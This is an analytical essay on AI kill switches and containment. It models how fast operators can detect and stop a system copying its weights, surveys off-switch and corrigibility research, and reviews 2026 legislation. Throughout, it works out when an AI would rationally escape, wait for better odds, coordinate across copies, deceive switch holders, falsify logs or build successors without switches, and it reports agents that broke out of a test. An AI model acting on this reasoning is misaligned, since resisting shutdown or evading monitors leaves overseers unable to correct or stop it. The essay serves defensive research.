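Eleven and a half days is close to normal for companies that discover an intruder. In the break-ins that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median time before discovery was 11 days (*M-Trends 2025*). The median was 10 days for companies that found the intruder themselves and 26 days for those that heard from an outsider, which were more than half. Ransomware cases bring the overall figure down, with a median of only five days, because the attackers announce themselves in order to be paid.

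These figures probably overstate how well defenders do, because they leave out intrusions that nobody discovers. They also come from human intrusions into ordinary company networks, where thousands of people do unpredictable things every day. The workshop should do much better, since it has one system to watch and a short list of what that system is allowed to do.

Another case from 2026 suggests the July incident was not a one-off. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay matters more for containment than the damage does, because a government can't help search for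 copies of a system it doesn't know got out.

### How nuclear inspectors set their schedule

The International Atomic Energy Agency has faced a version of this problem for decades. Its inspectors have to visit often enough to discover that a government is diverting civilian nuclear material before the government has a bomb. The agency estimates how long it would take to make a bomb from the material and bases its inspection schedule on that estimate.

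The agency calls the first quantity conversion time. It is the time needed to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a nuclear weapon, excluding transport and final assembly. The estimate assumes that the government has prepared everything in advance and chosen the plan least likely to be discovered. The second quantity, the timeliness goal, is the target for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001 edition) gives these values:

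| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals only roughly match the conversion times. In the first row, a government that started right after an inspection could finish the metal parts in ten days, and inspectors who met their goal might discover it three weeks later. The agency accepts this delay partly because monthly visits are already a heavy burden. A late discovery is still useful, since other countries can respond to a government that has built one bomb. But operators who discover an unmonitored copy three weeks late may have no one to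 negotiate with and nothing to inspect.

Suppose the system breaks into the cabinet and connects it to a 1-gigabit-per-second line that the operators don't control. Sending the terabyte takes 2.2 hours and setting up the copy takes most of another hour, so copying time is about three hours. The operators need half an hour to investigate and decide, and an hourly licence may have its full hour left to run. That leaves an hour and a half to notice the break-in, so the method, applied strictly, would require an inspector to visit the workshop at least 16 times a day and never miss anything.

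The AI case is harder than the nuclear one for two reasons. Inspectors can detect stolen plutonium by weighing what remains, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Nuclear conversion times also depend on chemistry and metalworking, which change slowly, while copying time falls whenever networks get faster or a smaller model becomes good enough. An inspection schedule that was safe when the workshop opened could therefore be too slow a year later, even if nothing in the building had changed.

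The agency may also relax its goals for a country once it concludes that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. The workshop's operators might want to do the same after a year without incidents, but a system waiting for a longer gap between inspections would also have a clean record.

### The workshop's response time

With daily inspections and hourly licences, the workshop's response time averages 15.7 hours, if the operators keep to OpenAI's 30-minute limit for deciding. Copying takes three hours, so the system would on average finish about five times as fast as the operators could stop it. They would win only with luck. To stop it in time, they would have to notice within about two hours, and the chance that a daily visit happens to fall in that window and succeeds is

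$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.9 = 7.5\%$$

If the system waits until the inspector has just left, the chance is zero.

Continuous sensing cuts the time it takes to notice a break-in to about two and a half minutes on average. The enclosure described earlier answers a message every minute, and the operators treat three missed answers in a row as an alarm. The first missed answer comes on average half a minute after the break-in, and the third comes two minutes later. The table combines this detection time with one-minute licences and assumes that the disks and network equipment lose power at the same time as the accelerators.

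| Arrangement | Noticing | Understanding and deciding | Shutting off | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily inspection, hourly licences | 14.7 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 15.7 hours |
| Daily inspection, one-minute licences | 14.7 hours | 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 15.2 hours |
| Continuous sensing, hourly licences | 2.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 63 minutes |
| Continuous sensing, one-minute licences | 2.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 33 minutes |
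| The same, with automatic refusal of licences | 2.5 minutes | none | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |

Better sensors account for nearly all of the time saved. Once they are in place, one-minute licences cut the remaining total almost in half. People then account for 30 of the 33 minutes left, so any large further reduction has to come from shortening the time they take.

Thirty-three minutes is well under three hours, but the total stays that low only if the workshop's operators respond within the time limit, and they may not. If they took as long as OpenAI did on 19 July, the total would be more than five and a half hours, and the copy would be running before they acted, even with perfect sensors.

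This is the main reason to refuse licences automatically after three missed answers, since a mistaken stop would set the workshop back perhaps a few hours. Automatic refusal is harder to justify for an AI system that runs a hospital or a power grid, where a mistaken stop might injure someone. Operators there may have to leave the decision to a person and slow the copying instead.

It also does nothing while the enclosure stays intact, and OpenAI's agents did their damage by misusing connections they were allowed to have. If the workshop's system leaked its weights that way, the operators would again have to rely on logs, and their response time would be closer to OpenAI's eleven and a half days than to three minutes.

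The cap on outgoing data is the better defence against such a leak, because it works even when nobody understands what is happening. OpenAI took 54 days from the first unauthorised internet access to the alarm that led to the shutdown. Under the workshop's cap, only about half of the weights would have got out in that time, and an incomplete set is of little use. However, the full weights of a smaller successor would have got out long before the alarm.

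## Would the system try to escape the switch, and does the risk of being caught deter it?

These delays matter only if the AI system tries to escape. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has given the best-known argument that it would: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off-switch helps it do its job. The same reasoning applies to curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi, and it doesn't require the machine to fear death or dislike people.

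Russell concluded that AI systems will act to preserve themselves given "more or less *any* definite objective". *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) examines the exceptions this wording allows. Experiments have already found some resistance to shutdown in AI systems.

### How general is the argument?

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if a system's goal takes time to achieve, any chance that people will stop the system first lowers the expected result. The philosopher Gallow has objected that the general tendency toward self-preservation is weak. For an agent with randomly chosen desires, Gallow wrote, "we should not give better than even odds" to choices that promote its survival. Clark replies that an early shutdown always hinders a goal that depends on the system running, whatever is true of random desires. The workshop's system has to run machines for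 years, so its goal is probably of this kind. But Clark concedes that the argument establishes only an incentive, which may be too weak for the system to act on.

A system that values human welfare still has an incentive to escape the switch. It has a reason not to harm people, but it could make them less likely to use the switch, for example by becoming indispensable or by manipulating whoever holds it. Clark points out that those who hold the switch are usually a tiny part of the population whose welfare counts. If the workshop has three operators and serves 10,000 customers, a system that simply adds up everyone's welfare would give the operators about 0.03 per cent of the weight.

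A more promising exception is a system that is unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, such a robot can prefer to leave its switch working, because a rational human presses it only when that improves the outcome. Suppose the workshop's system assigns a job a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the operators and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth −2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the operators know which it is, leaving the decision to them is worth 6 on average, because they will stop the job only if it is bad.

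This reason for deferring weakens as the system grows more confident. If it is 95 per cent sure the job is good, going ahead is worth 8.5 and leaving the decision to operators who never make mistakes is worth 9.5. But if the operators mistakenly stop one good job in five, leaving it to them is worth only 7.6, so the system does better without the switch.

Uncertainty also doesn't help if the designers are wrong about what the system should be uncertain about. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical system that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but has to learn what satisfies them. It would readily investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

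### Systems that seek shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building a system whose only final goal is to be shut down. The designers put obstacles between the system and its off-button, and remove them once it has done useful work. If the system develops a dangerous ability, it should use that ability to reach the button. To guard against hacking, for example, the designers could lock the button in a safe that the system can open only by cracking its codes. For a robot confined to a room, they could put the button just outside the door.

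The workshop's operators could put a shutdown button on the outside of the cabinet, in the other building. A robot arm that got that far could attack the seals, but a shutdown-seeking system would use the arm to press the button. Once shut down, the system couldn't do anything more, whereas a system told to make 1,000 paperclips might keep making and counting them to be sure it had reached the target.

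Conitzer suggests making shutdown the system's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The system would run in a weak sandbox (a restricted computing environment) inside a strong one, with the shutdown button between the two. Any system capable enough to worry its designers should be able to get out of the inner sandbox and reach the button. To prove that this works, Conitzer has to assume that developers will test a system that can reach the button before they build one that can break out completely, that the system will press the button at once, and that the developers will then stop building stronger systems. Developers might instead make the button harder to reach and start again.

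Shutdown-seeking could also make the copying problem worse. Conitzer warns that a system might first start other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world to make success more certain. Goldstein and Robinson add that if a system regarded its copies as part of itself, it might try to destroy the whole world to be sure of shutting them all down. If it sought only a temporary shutdown, it might set up defences to protect itself while off.

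A more ordinary problem is that the system could misbehave to make the operators shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson propose a "slow shutdown", in which the operators first cut the system's computing power so far that it can do almost nothing, but leave it on. Misbehaving would then get it shut down later than doing the work would. The throttling circuits described earlier could reduce the computing power, as long as the system runs only on chips that have them.

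### Passing the switch on

Even a system that accepts its own switch may build machines that don't have one. Soares and colleagues therefore set five conditions for a good solution:

1. The system shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other systems only if they obey shutdown too.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal work.

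They then tested an idea of Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, which is to make the system indifferent to the button. Let $U_N$ be the score it gets for normal work and $U_S$ a score that rewards a proper shutdown. Its overall score is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f & \text{if someone does} \end{cases}$$

where the correction $f$ makes up the expected difference between the two cases:

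$$f = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}]$$

The system's expected score is now the same whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any score to prevent or cause a press. But it also plans exactly as if nobody would ever press the button, so it assigns no value to making shutdown work.

Suppose the workshop's system is building a successor to run a second set of machines. Giving the successor a shutdown receiver lowers the system's score for normal work by 1 point. Without the receiver, the machines would keep running after a shutdown, which $U_S$ penalises by 1,000 points.

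| | Successor with a switch | Successor without a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if someone does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 99 | 1,100 |
| Corrected score if someone presses it | 99 | 100 |

The indifferent system leaves out the switch because the correction cancels the whole penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how great the harm. In their example, the system writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction project and won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop on command.

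Without the correction, the system would include the switch in its successor. If there were a 10 per cent chance that someone would press the button, a successor with the switch would score 89.1 on average, compared with −10 for one without it. But with the switch included, the system would score 99 if nobody pressed the button and 0 if someone did, so it would have a strong reason to prevent anyone from pressing it.

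Indifference can also lead a system to arrange its own shutdown after bad outcomes. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a system scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It builds a tiny arm that presses its shutdown button after tails. Because it plans as if the button won't be pressed, it counts only the cases in which the arm stays still, and all of those are heads. A system with robot arms could physically arrange for its button to be pressed whenever a job went badly.

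Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the failure with successors, but it makes the system act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Armstrong has also described the wider "subagent problem", in which a rule about what a system may do is of little use because the system can build another system that the rule doesn't cover. Penalties don't solve this problem. Soares and colleagues expect a system penalized for building machines without switches to look for an action that its definition of "building" leaves out. In the workshop, that might mean ordering a computer from an unwitting supplier.

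Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, describes a machine that switches itself off but leaves "an army of its minions and hired help" to finish its work. Part of the problem is deciding what counts as the machine. Tyler proposes that the machine treat the helpers it builds as parts of itself, keep track of its subcontractors, and stop all of them during a quiet period before it switches off. Tyler also recommends that operators regularly turn the machine off and inspect it.

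Tyler thinks this is fairly tractable, partly because designers can keep the value of being off equal to the value of being on. That is very close to the indifference that Soares and colleagues found inadequate. The quiet period is more useful because the operators can check whether every machine has stopped, but it won't reveal helpers they don't know about.

A system's attitude to its own switch may also not carry over to its successors. The forum post *foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard* distinguishes preferences about the world from preferences about one's own actions. An AI system that wants there to be more human lives will build a successor that wants the same, because that helps to bring them about. If the system only objects to committing murder itself, it has no such reason to pass the objection on. Refusing to disable its own switch is a preference of this narrower kind.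 A preference that people be able to stop powerful machines is about the world, so it might carry over, but it is harder to train into a system, and nobody has shown that such training works reliably.

### When is an escape attempt worth the risk?

If the system does have a reason to escape, the operators can still try to make an attempt a bad bet. Let $p$ be its chance of success, $F$ the value it puts on freedom, $C$ the value of capture, and $S$ the value of staying under the operators' control. It attempts an escape if

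$$pF + (1-p)C > S, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{S-C}{F-C}$$

With $F = 100$, $C = 0$ and $S = 60$, the system tries to escape only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent.

The operators can raise this threshold by making staying more attractive or capture worse for the system. If they give the system more of the work it values, for example, $S$ might rise to 90 and the threshold to 90 per cent. But if they respond to an attempt by only repairing the damage and letting the system carry on, $C$ might be 50 and the threshold only 20 per cent. OpenAI did much the same in early July, when it rebuilt the server its agents had taken over and resumed the test.

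The formula assumes that the operators notice every failed attempt. If they notice none, failure costs the system nothing and it goes on receiving $S$. Any chance of success is then worth taking, and it can try again the next day. This is the main thing that tamper evidence changes. If the operators detect a fraction $e$ of failed attempts, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{e(S-C)}{(F-S) + e(S-C)}$$

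| Failed attempts that the operators detect | The system tries if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| All | 60% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 10% | 13% |
| None | 0% |

Daily inspections are therefore more useful for deterring escapes than for stopping them. An inspector usually arrives too late to stop a successful escape, but after a failed attempt the system is still in the cabinet. The threshold is nearly as high when inspectors detect nine in ten failed attempts as when they detect all of them, but most of the deterrent is lost if the robot arms can repair a seal so well that inspectors notice only one in ten.

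Fast detection also lowers $p$ itself. Suppose a method of breaking into the cabinet works nine times in ten if nobody interferes. With daily inspections, the operators have at best a 7.5 per cent chance of stopping the copy in time, so $p$ is about 83 per cent and the system tries. To bring $p$ down to 60 per cent, they would have to stop a third of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Continuous sensing with automatic refusal of licences should stop a far larger share of physical break-ins than that.

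Evidence that arrives after a successful escape has a weaker effect, because it can only make freedom worth less. If the system expected people to hunt down its copies and $F$ fell to 70, it would try to escape only if its chance of success were above 86 per cent.

### Three doubtful assumptions

The calculation assumes that the system's goals are stable. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI system might change its goals, as people sometimes do. If there were a 1 per cent chance each month that the workshop's system came to value freedom enough to try to escape, the chance of this happening within five years would be about 45 per cent. Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, doubts that powerful systems will pursue one fixed goal at all, and thinks their goals may be partial or malleable. Such goals would make a single-minded escape less likely, but they would make the system harder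 to deter, because the operators couldn't tell what it would mind losing.

Deterrence also assumes that the system judges its chances correctly. If it believes it has a 70 per cent chance of escaping when the true figure is 10 per cent, it will try, and the operators will usually catch it. They therefore need defences that can stop an attempt as well as discourage one. Hidden sensors could help to catch the system, but they would deter it only if it allows for sensors it hasn't found. Some systems may never consider the risk. OpenAI's agents in July were looking for the answers to a test, and a system focused on a task like that may break out without considering what happens if it fails.

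The last assumption is that there is only one attempt. Copies of the same model may run in many workshops and share the same goals, so that a single success counts as a success for all of them. If each has a 5 per cent chance and their chances are independent, none would try alone. But if $n$ of them try together, the chance that at least one escapes is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which passes 60 per cent at 18 workshops. Operators who calculate the risk for one site at a time would miss this. It is a strong reason to share alarms between sites, and to stop every copy of a model when one of them tries to escape.

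### What if the system waits?

The strongest objection is that a capable system won't try to escape while its chances are poor. *Can we just pull the plug?* warns that it would wait until they improved. In a 2023 discussion that Aaronson published as *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Yudkowsky said that a system that is smart enough "doesn't play its hand prematurely" and cooperates until it expects to win.

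Suppose the workshop's system has a 30 per cent chance of escaping today and expects a 90 per cent chance in two years, because it will have learned more and the operators will have relaxed. Trying now is worth 30, staying is worth 60, and waiting to try later is worth up to 90. So for two years it would behave exactly like a system that never meant to leave. Testing it with small temptations wouldn't help much. Yudkowsky compared such tests to giving people five dollars to see whether they steal it, then trusting the honest ones with a billion.

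Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for two years, replied that anyone who stole a billion dollars had probably been dishonest earlier in life, and that nobody had acted on it in time. Coleman Hughes, who hosted the discussion, added that small frauds lead people to build defences that later stop larger ones. This is reasonable if people respond to small incidents, but they often don't. According to *Can we just pull the plug?*, AI companies that caught systems planning to steal their own weights decided that the systems were too incompetent to succeed or the tests too artificial.

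In a comment on Aaronson's post about not being terrified of AI, the computer scientist Boaz Barak made a different objection, that lying in wait requires perfect pretence and AI systems do nothing perfectly. A system that hid its intentions successfully on 99.9 per cent of days would have only a one-in-three chance of going three years without a slip. However, a slip exposes the system only if someone notices and understands it, and the systems at issue would make fewer mistakes than those Barak had in mind in 2023.

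Aaronson pointed out that when a dangerous new model appeared, slightly weaker models would already be in wide use, and people could use those to defend themselves. Yudkowsky asked why the weaker models wouldn't side with the new one. Aaronson didn't rule that out but saw no reason to be certain.

In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson also argues that a hostile system would need more than intelligence. It would need a stable power supply, robust connections to the physical world and probably human allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, thought a smart system could get these fairly easily by playing dumb, seeming nice, and then using persuasion or hacking. The workshop's operators have already supplied the power and the physical connections, so Aaronson's argument is less reassuring for them than for the operators of a chatbot.

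Waiting has risks for the system too, since the operators may improve their sensors or replace it. Yudkowsky allowed that a system might strike early if it expected later ones not to share its goals. If it expected to be replaced soon, $S$ might fall from 60 to 20, and a 30 per cent chance of success would then be enough for it to try to escape. Regular replacement therefore gives each system less time to prepare, but also less to lose by trying. A 30 per cent chance of an escape is still far too high, so replacement is a good policy only if the operators have already made escape very unlikely.

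Deterrence can still be useful despite this objection, but the operators have to keep $p$ low for as long as the system runs, even as it becomes more capable.

### The system's own alignment problem

A full copy of the system would presumably have the same goals. But encrypted weights and a cap on outgoing data may leave the system with no practical way to copy itself. It would then have to build or train something new, and like AI developers now, it would have to make sure that a powerful new system pursues the intended goals.

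*My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* describes a cryptographic off-switch. Developers would train a secret shutdown command into the model's weights, and the model couldn't find it even by examining them. Aaronson argues that the model shouldn't know how to remove the command "without completely recreating itself from scratch", which might also destroy behaviour that it wants to keep. The switch's great advantage over a sealed cabinet is that every exact copy of the weights would contain it, though the operators would still have to find the copy and get the command to it.

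Aaronson was more cautious in his 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*. A system that can't find the command might still wrap itself in a program that blocks anything resembling one, or train a second system without the command. He leaves open how to define a switch that a model can remove only by giving up abilities it isn't willing to lose. The mathematics behind the hidden command also needs more work, since other researchers have found technical problems in the paper it relies on.

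The effect on deterrence could be large. Suppose a successor has a probability $a$ of sharing the original's goals, and is otherwise worth nothing to it. With $C = 0$, the system should try only if

$$p > \frac{S}{aF}$$

If $a$ is 0.8, the threshold rises from 60 to 75 per cent. If $a$ is 0.5, the system shouldn't try to escape even if it is certain to succeed, because gambling on a successor is worth 50 and staying is worth 60.

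Goldstein and Robinson likewise expect AI systems that design others to face "very similar problems to humans interested in designing AIs". A shutdown-seeking system would therefore have a reason to build safe helpers, and might well make them shutdown-seeking too. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this makes the subagent problem less serious than it looks. Their argument is plausible for a system that understands the danger and cares about the result, but the indifferent system in the earlier example understood the danger and still left out the switch to save one point.

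The system might also find alignment easier than people have. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that if alignment is easy for people, it may be easy for AI too, which could start by building a slightly more capable successor that it can still trust. The essay is about AI systems that help people, but a system that wanted to escape could use the same method. If alignment is easy, though, the operators' own system is more likely to have the goals they intended. The worst case for them is a system that they failed to align but that can align its successors.

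A small public model with a modest task, such as renting a server, doesn't need to share all the original system's goals. The alignment problem therefore deters the system much more from handing control of the future to a powerful successor than from using a simple helper to get a full copy of itself out.

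## Who should hold the switch, and would they use it?

Good sensors and short licences don't help if the person who can stop the AI system chooses not to, as when OpenAI's responders let the hacking test continue after the June alarm. Whoever holds the switch can also stop a system that is doing nothing wrong, or be influenced by the system or by someone who wants to misuse the switch.

| Holder | Failing to act | Acting wrongly | Capture or deception |
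|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Loses revenue by stopping, and may not control the hardware | Fairly unlikely, because it pays for its mistakes | The system can falsify the logs that staff rely on |
| Government | Often learns late, and needs legal authority | May stop too much, or act for political reasons | Depends largely on what companies report |
| Several parties who must agree | May not agree in time | Less likely if a stop needs several approvals | One false report may deceive them all |
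| Automatic trigger | Misses whatever its sensors don't measure | May treat a fault as an attack | The system may learn what sets it off |

### Developers and governments

The company that develops or runs a system usually knows it best and can stop it without asking anyone. But the company may have less control than it seems to have. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, imagine a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented datacentre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending the firm false logs. The model's developer cannot control the adapted agent or its hardware, and the firm sees no reason to act.

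Outsiders may notice a problem first, as Hugging Face did in July. The campaign group ControlAI warns in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who spots a problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them. The group wants governments to have switches too, and suggests an international one.

A government can stop several companies at once without losing sales, but its legal powers may not suit the problem. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the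 controls later that month. Alan Rozenshtein concluded in the legal publication Lawfare that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

The June order took effect because Anthropic complied. Colgan and colleagues find that if a company couldn't or wouldn't act, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time. Even after the power is cut, a datacentre may keep running on backup power, as happened in two recent cases when the grid connection failed.

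A national switch also has limited reach, which was apparently one of the arguments in Britain, where the government rejected calls for a kill switch in September (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

### Splitting the key

The workshop's licences depend on one private key, so whoever holds that key controls the switch. A threshold signature divides this power among $n$ people, any $m$ of whom can sign together.

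The simplest case, in which any two people can sign, uses a straight line. The key is the number at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives one other point on the line. Any two holders can work out the line, and so the key, from their points, but a single point reveals nothing about the key. If the key is 7 and the line is $f(x) = 7 + 3x$, three holders receive $f(1) = 10$, $f(2) = 13$ and $f(3) = 16$. The first two could recover the key as $2 \times 10 - 13 = 7$.

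They can also sign without revealing their numbers to each other. In some schemes, a signature is in effect the key multiplied by a number $h$ computed from the message, using a kind of multiplication that nobody can feasibly undo. One holder sends $10h$, another sends $13h$, and anyone can combine them:

$$2(10h) - 13h = 7h$$

This is the signature that the whole key would have produced, so the chip can check it with a single public key, regardless of who signed. For higher thresholds, the designers replace the line with a curve that takes $m$ points to determine. Real schemes also use far larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around.

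Requiring more approvals makes a system harder to stop if the switch relies on a stop signal, but easier to stop if the system needs licences to keep running. If $m$ of $n$ holders must approve a stop signal, stopping the system takes $m$ people. If $m$ must approve each licence, $n - m + 1$ people can stop the system by refusing, because too few holders remain to approve the next one. With five holders and a threshold of four, stopping the system takes four people with a stop signal and two with licences.

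Suppose that in an emergency the workshop's system has a 20 per cent chance of deceiving each of five holders. In an ordinary hour, each holder has a 2 per cent chance of failing to sign because of a broken server or a mistake. If all these events are independent, the results are:

| Approvals required | Stop signal fails in an emergency | Holders renew the licence in an emergency | Accidental stops a year with hourly licences |
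|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% | almost none |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% | 0.007 |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% | 0.7 |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% | 34 |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | 0.03% | about 840 |

Requiring four of five holders to sign each licence is much safer than requiring three, but it would stop the workshop by accident every eleven days. Better equipment can prevent most of these stops. If each holder missed only 0.2 per cent of the hourly signatures, accidental stops would fall to about one every three years.

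The assumption that the five holders would decide independently is doubtful, because one convincing report could deceive them all. They should therefore get their evidence from different sensors. They also shouldn't all work for the same company, where one director could tell them to sign.

Nobody is going to approve licences by hand every hour for years, so each holder would have a server that signs them automatically until the holder intervenes. The system would still stop if a cut cable kept new licences from reaching it, but if the holders hesitated and did nothing, it would keep running.

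### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. The bill does not cover the workshop if it sells machines and repairs but not access to its model.

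The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days. The bill doesn't require special hardware. The word "hardware" appears only in its definition of an AI system, so an ordinary software command would probably be enough.

After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these actions, but would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the national intelligence director. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

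Defying an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just qualifies, that is about 15 times its daily revenue from the system. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from the system would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors argue that no law currently guarantees that developers can stop their own systems, and Rep. Ted Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a kill switch. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust AI with more important work if someone can stop it. Lieu compares the switch to those on subways and jet skis, and to an iPhone that its owner can erase after a theft. The iPhone comparison is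 awkward because the owner decides whether to erase the phone, while the bill would let the government decide whether to stop an AI system. Lieu's comparison with product recalls is better, because governments already order recalls when food or consumer goods turn out to be dangerous.

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it is "dangerously unclear" who would trigger the kill switches that lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off and when using them would be justified. The Lieu–Moran bill is fairly clear about who decides, but it leaves open whether "shut down" includes copies that customers run on their own computers.

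The bill is vaguest about the grounds for a shutdown. An incident can mean unintended behaviour that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It can also mean any case outside testing in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault might qualify. The response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a full shutdown for something so small, but the Secretary would decide what is proportionate.

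Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both the July break-in and Anthropic's case in June, but the definition may also be too narrow to cover either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes structured testing, and that the July break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. The department might reply that the bill defines red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, as taking place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left. Anthropic's case may not fit the definition either, because researchers had found a way around a safeguard but no system had escaped control.

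At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. If it doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus and his party takes control of the House.

### Europe's stop button

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the switch to people closer to the machine. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can use a stop button or something similar to bring them to a halt in a safe state. Providers must also enable these overseers to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output.

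Under the original timetable, these rules were due to apply from August 2026 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The workshop's system would probably count as high-risk only if it served as a safety component of the machines.

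Article 14 requires something much closer to an industrial emergency stop than to a containment measure. It doesn't explicitly require the stop button to keep working if the system tries to disable it, and a provider could comply without tamper evidence or licences.

### A target for attackers

A switch that lets the right people stop a system might also let the wrong people stop it. This was Nvidia's main objection to kill switches in its chips in 2025, when it argued that attackers could exploit them. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, applies the same objection to switches for AI agents. The Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993, encrypted calls and data but gave the government a way to read them. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw in that access system. O'Grady concedes that the comparison is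 imperfect, since the chip endangered people's secrets while a kill switch endangers services they depend on.

Licences offer partial protection against misuse of the switch. An attacker who steals the private key for Petrie's chips can use it to keep them running but not to stop them. To do that, the attacker has to block new licences until the old ones run out. With a stop signal, a stolen key could be enough to shut down every chip at once.

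The risk remains if one authority issues licences for most of the world's chips, because destroying its key would eventually stop them all. A 2024 paper described on Slashdot proposes such licences but warns that criminals might exploit the switch. Splitting the key reduces the risk. If signing a licence requires any three of five shares, an attacker would have to steal three to sign licences or destroy three to prevent anyone from signing them. The objection is much weaker for the workshop, where a malicious stop would only interrupt work at one site.

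O'Grady also asks which foreign governments would run American AI agents if the United States could turn them off. The June order, aimed at foreign nationals, makes this a reasonable worry. Shared keys can't fully resolve it. If five countries each hold a share and any one of them can renew the licences alone, no country has to fear being cut off, but the AI system needs to deceive or corrupt only one of the five. A high threshold protects against that but lets a small group of countries cut off the rest.

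### Why holders hesitate

Stopping the workshop for an afternoon costs money whether or not the alarm is real. Let $\pi$ be the probability that it is real, $K$ the cost of stopping and $H$ the harm that a stop would prevent. Stopping is worth the cost if

$$\pi H > K, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \pi > \frac{K}{H}$$

Suppose stopping an AI system costs $50,000, while an escape would cost its operators $1 million and everyone together $1 billion. Operators who consider only their own losses will stop the system if the alarm has at least a 5 per cent chance of being real. If they count everyone's losses, a 0.005 per cent chance is enough.

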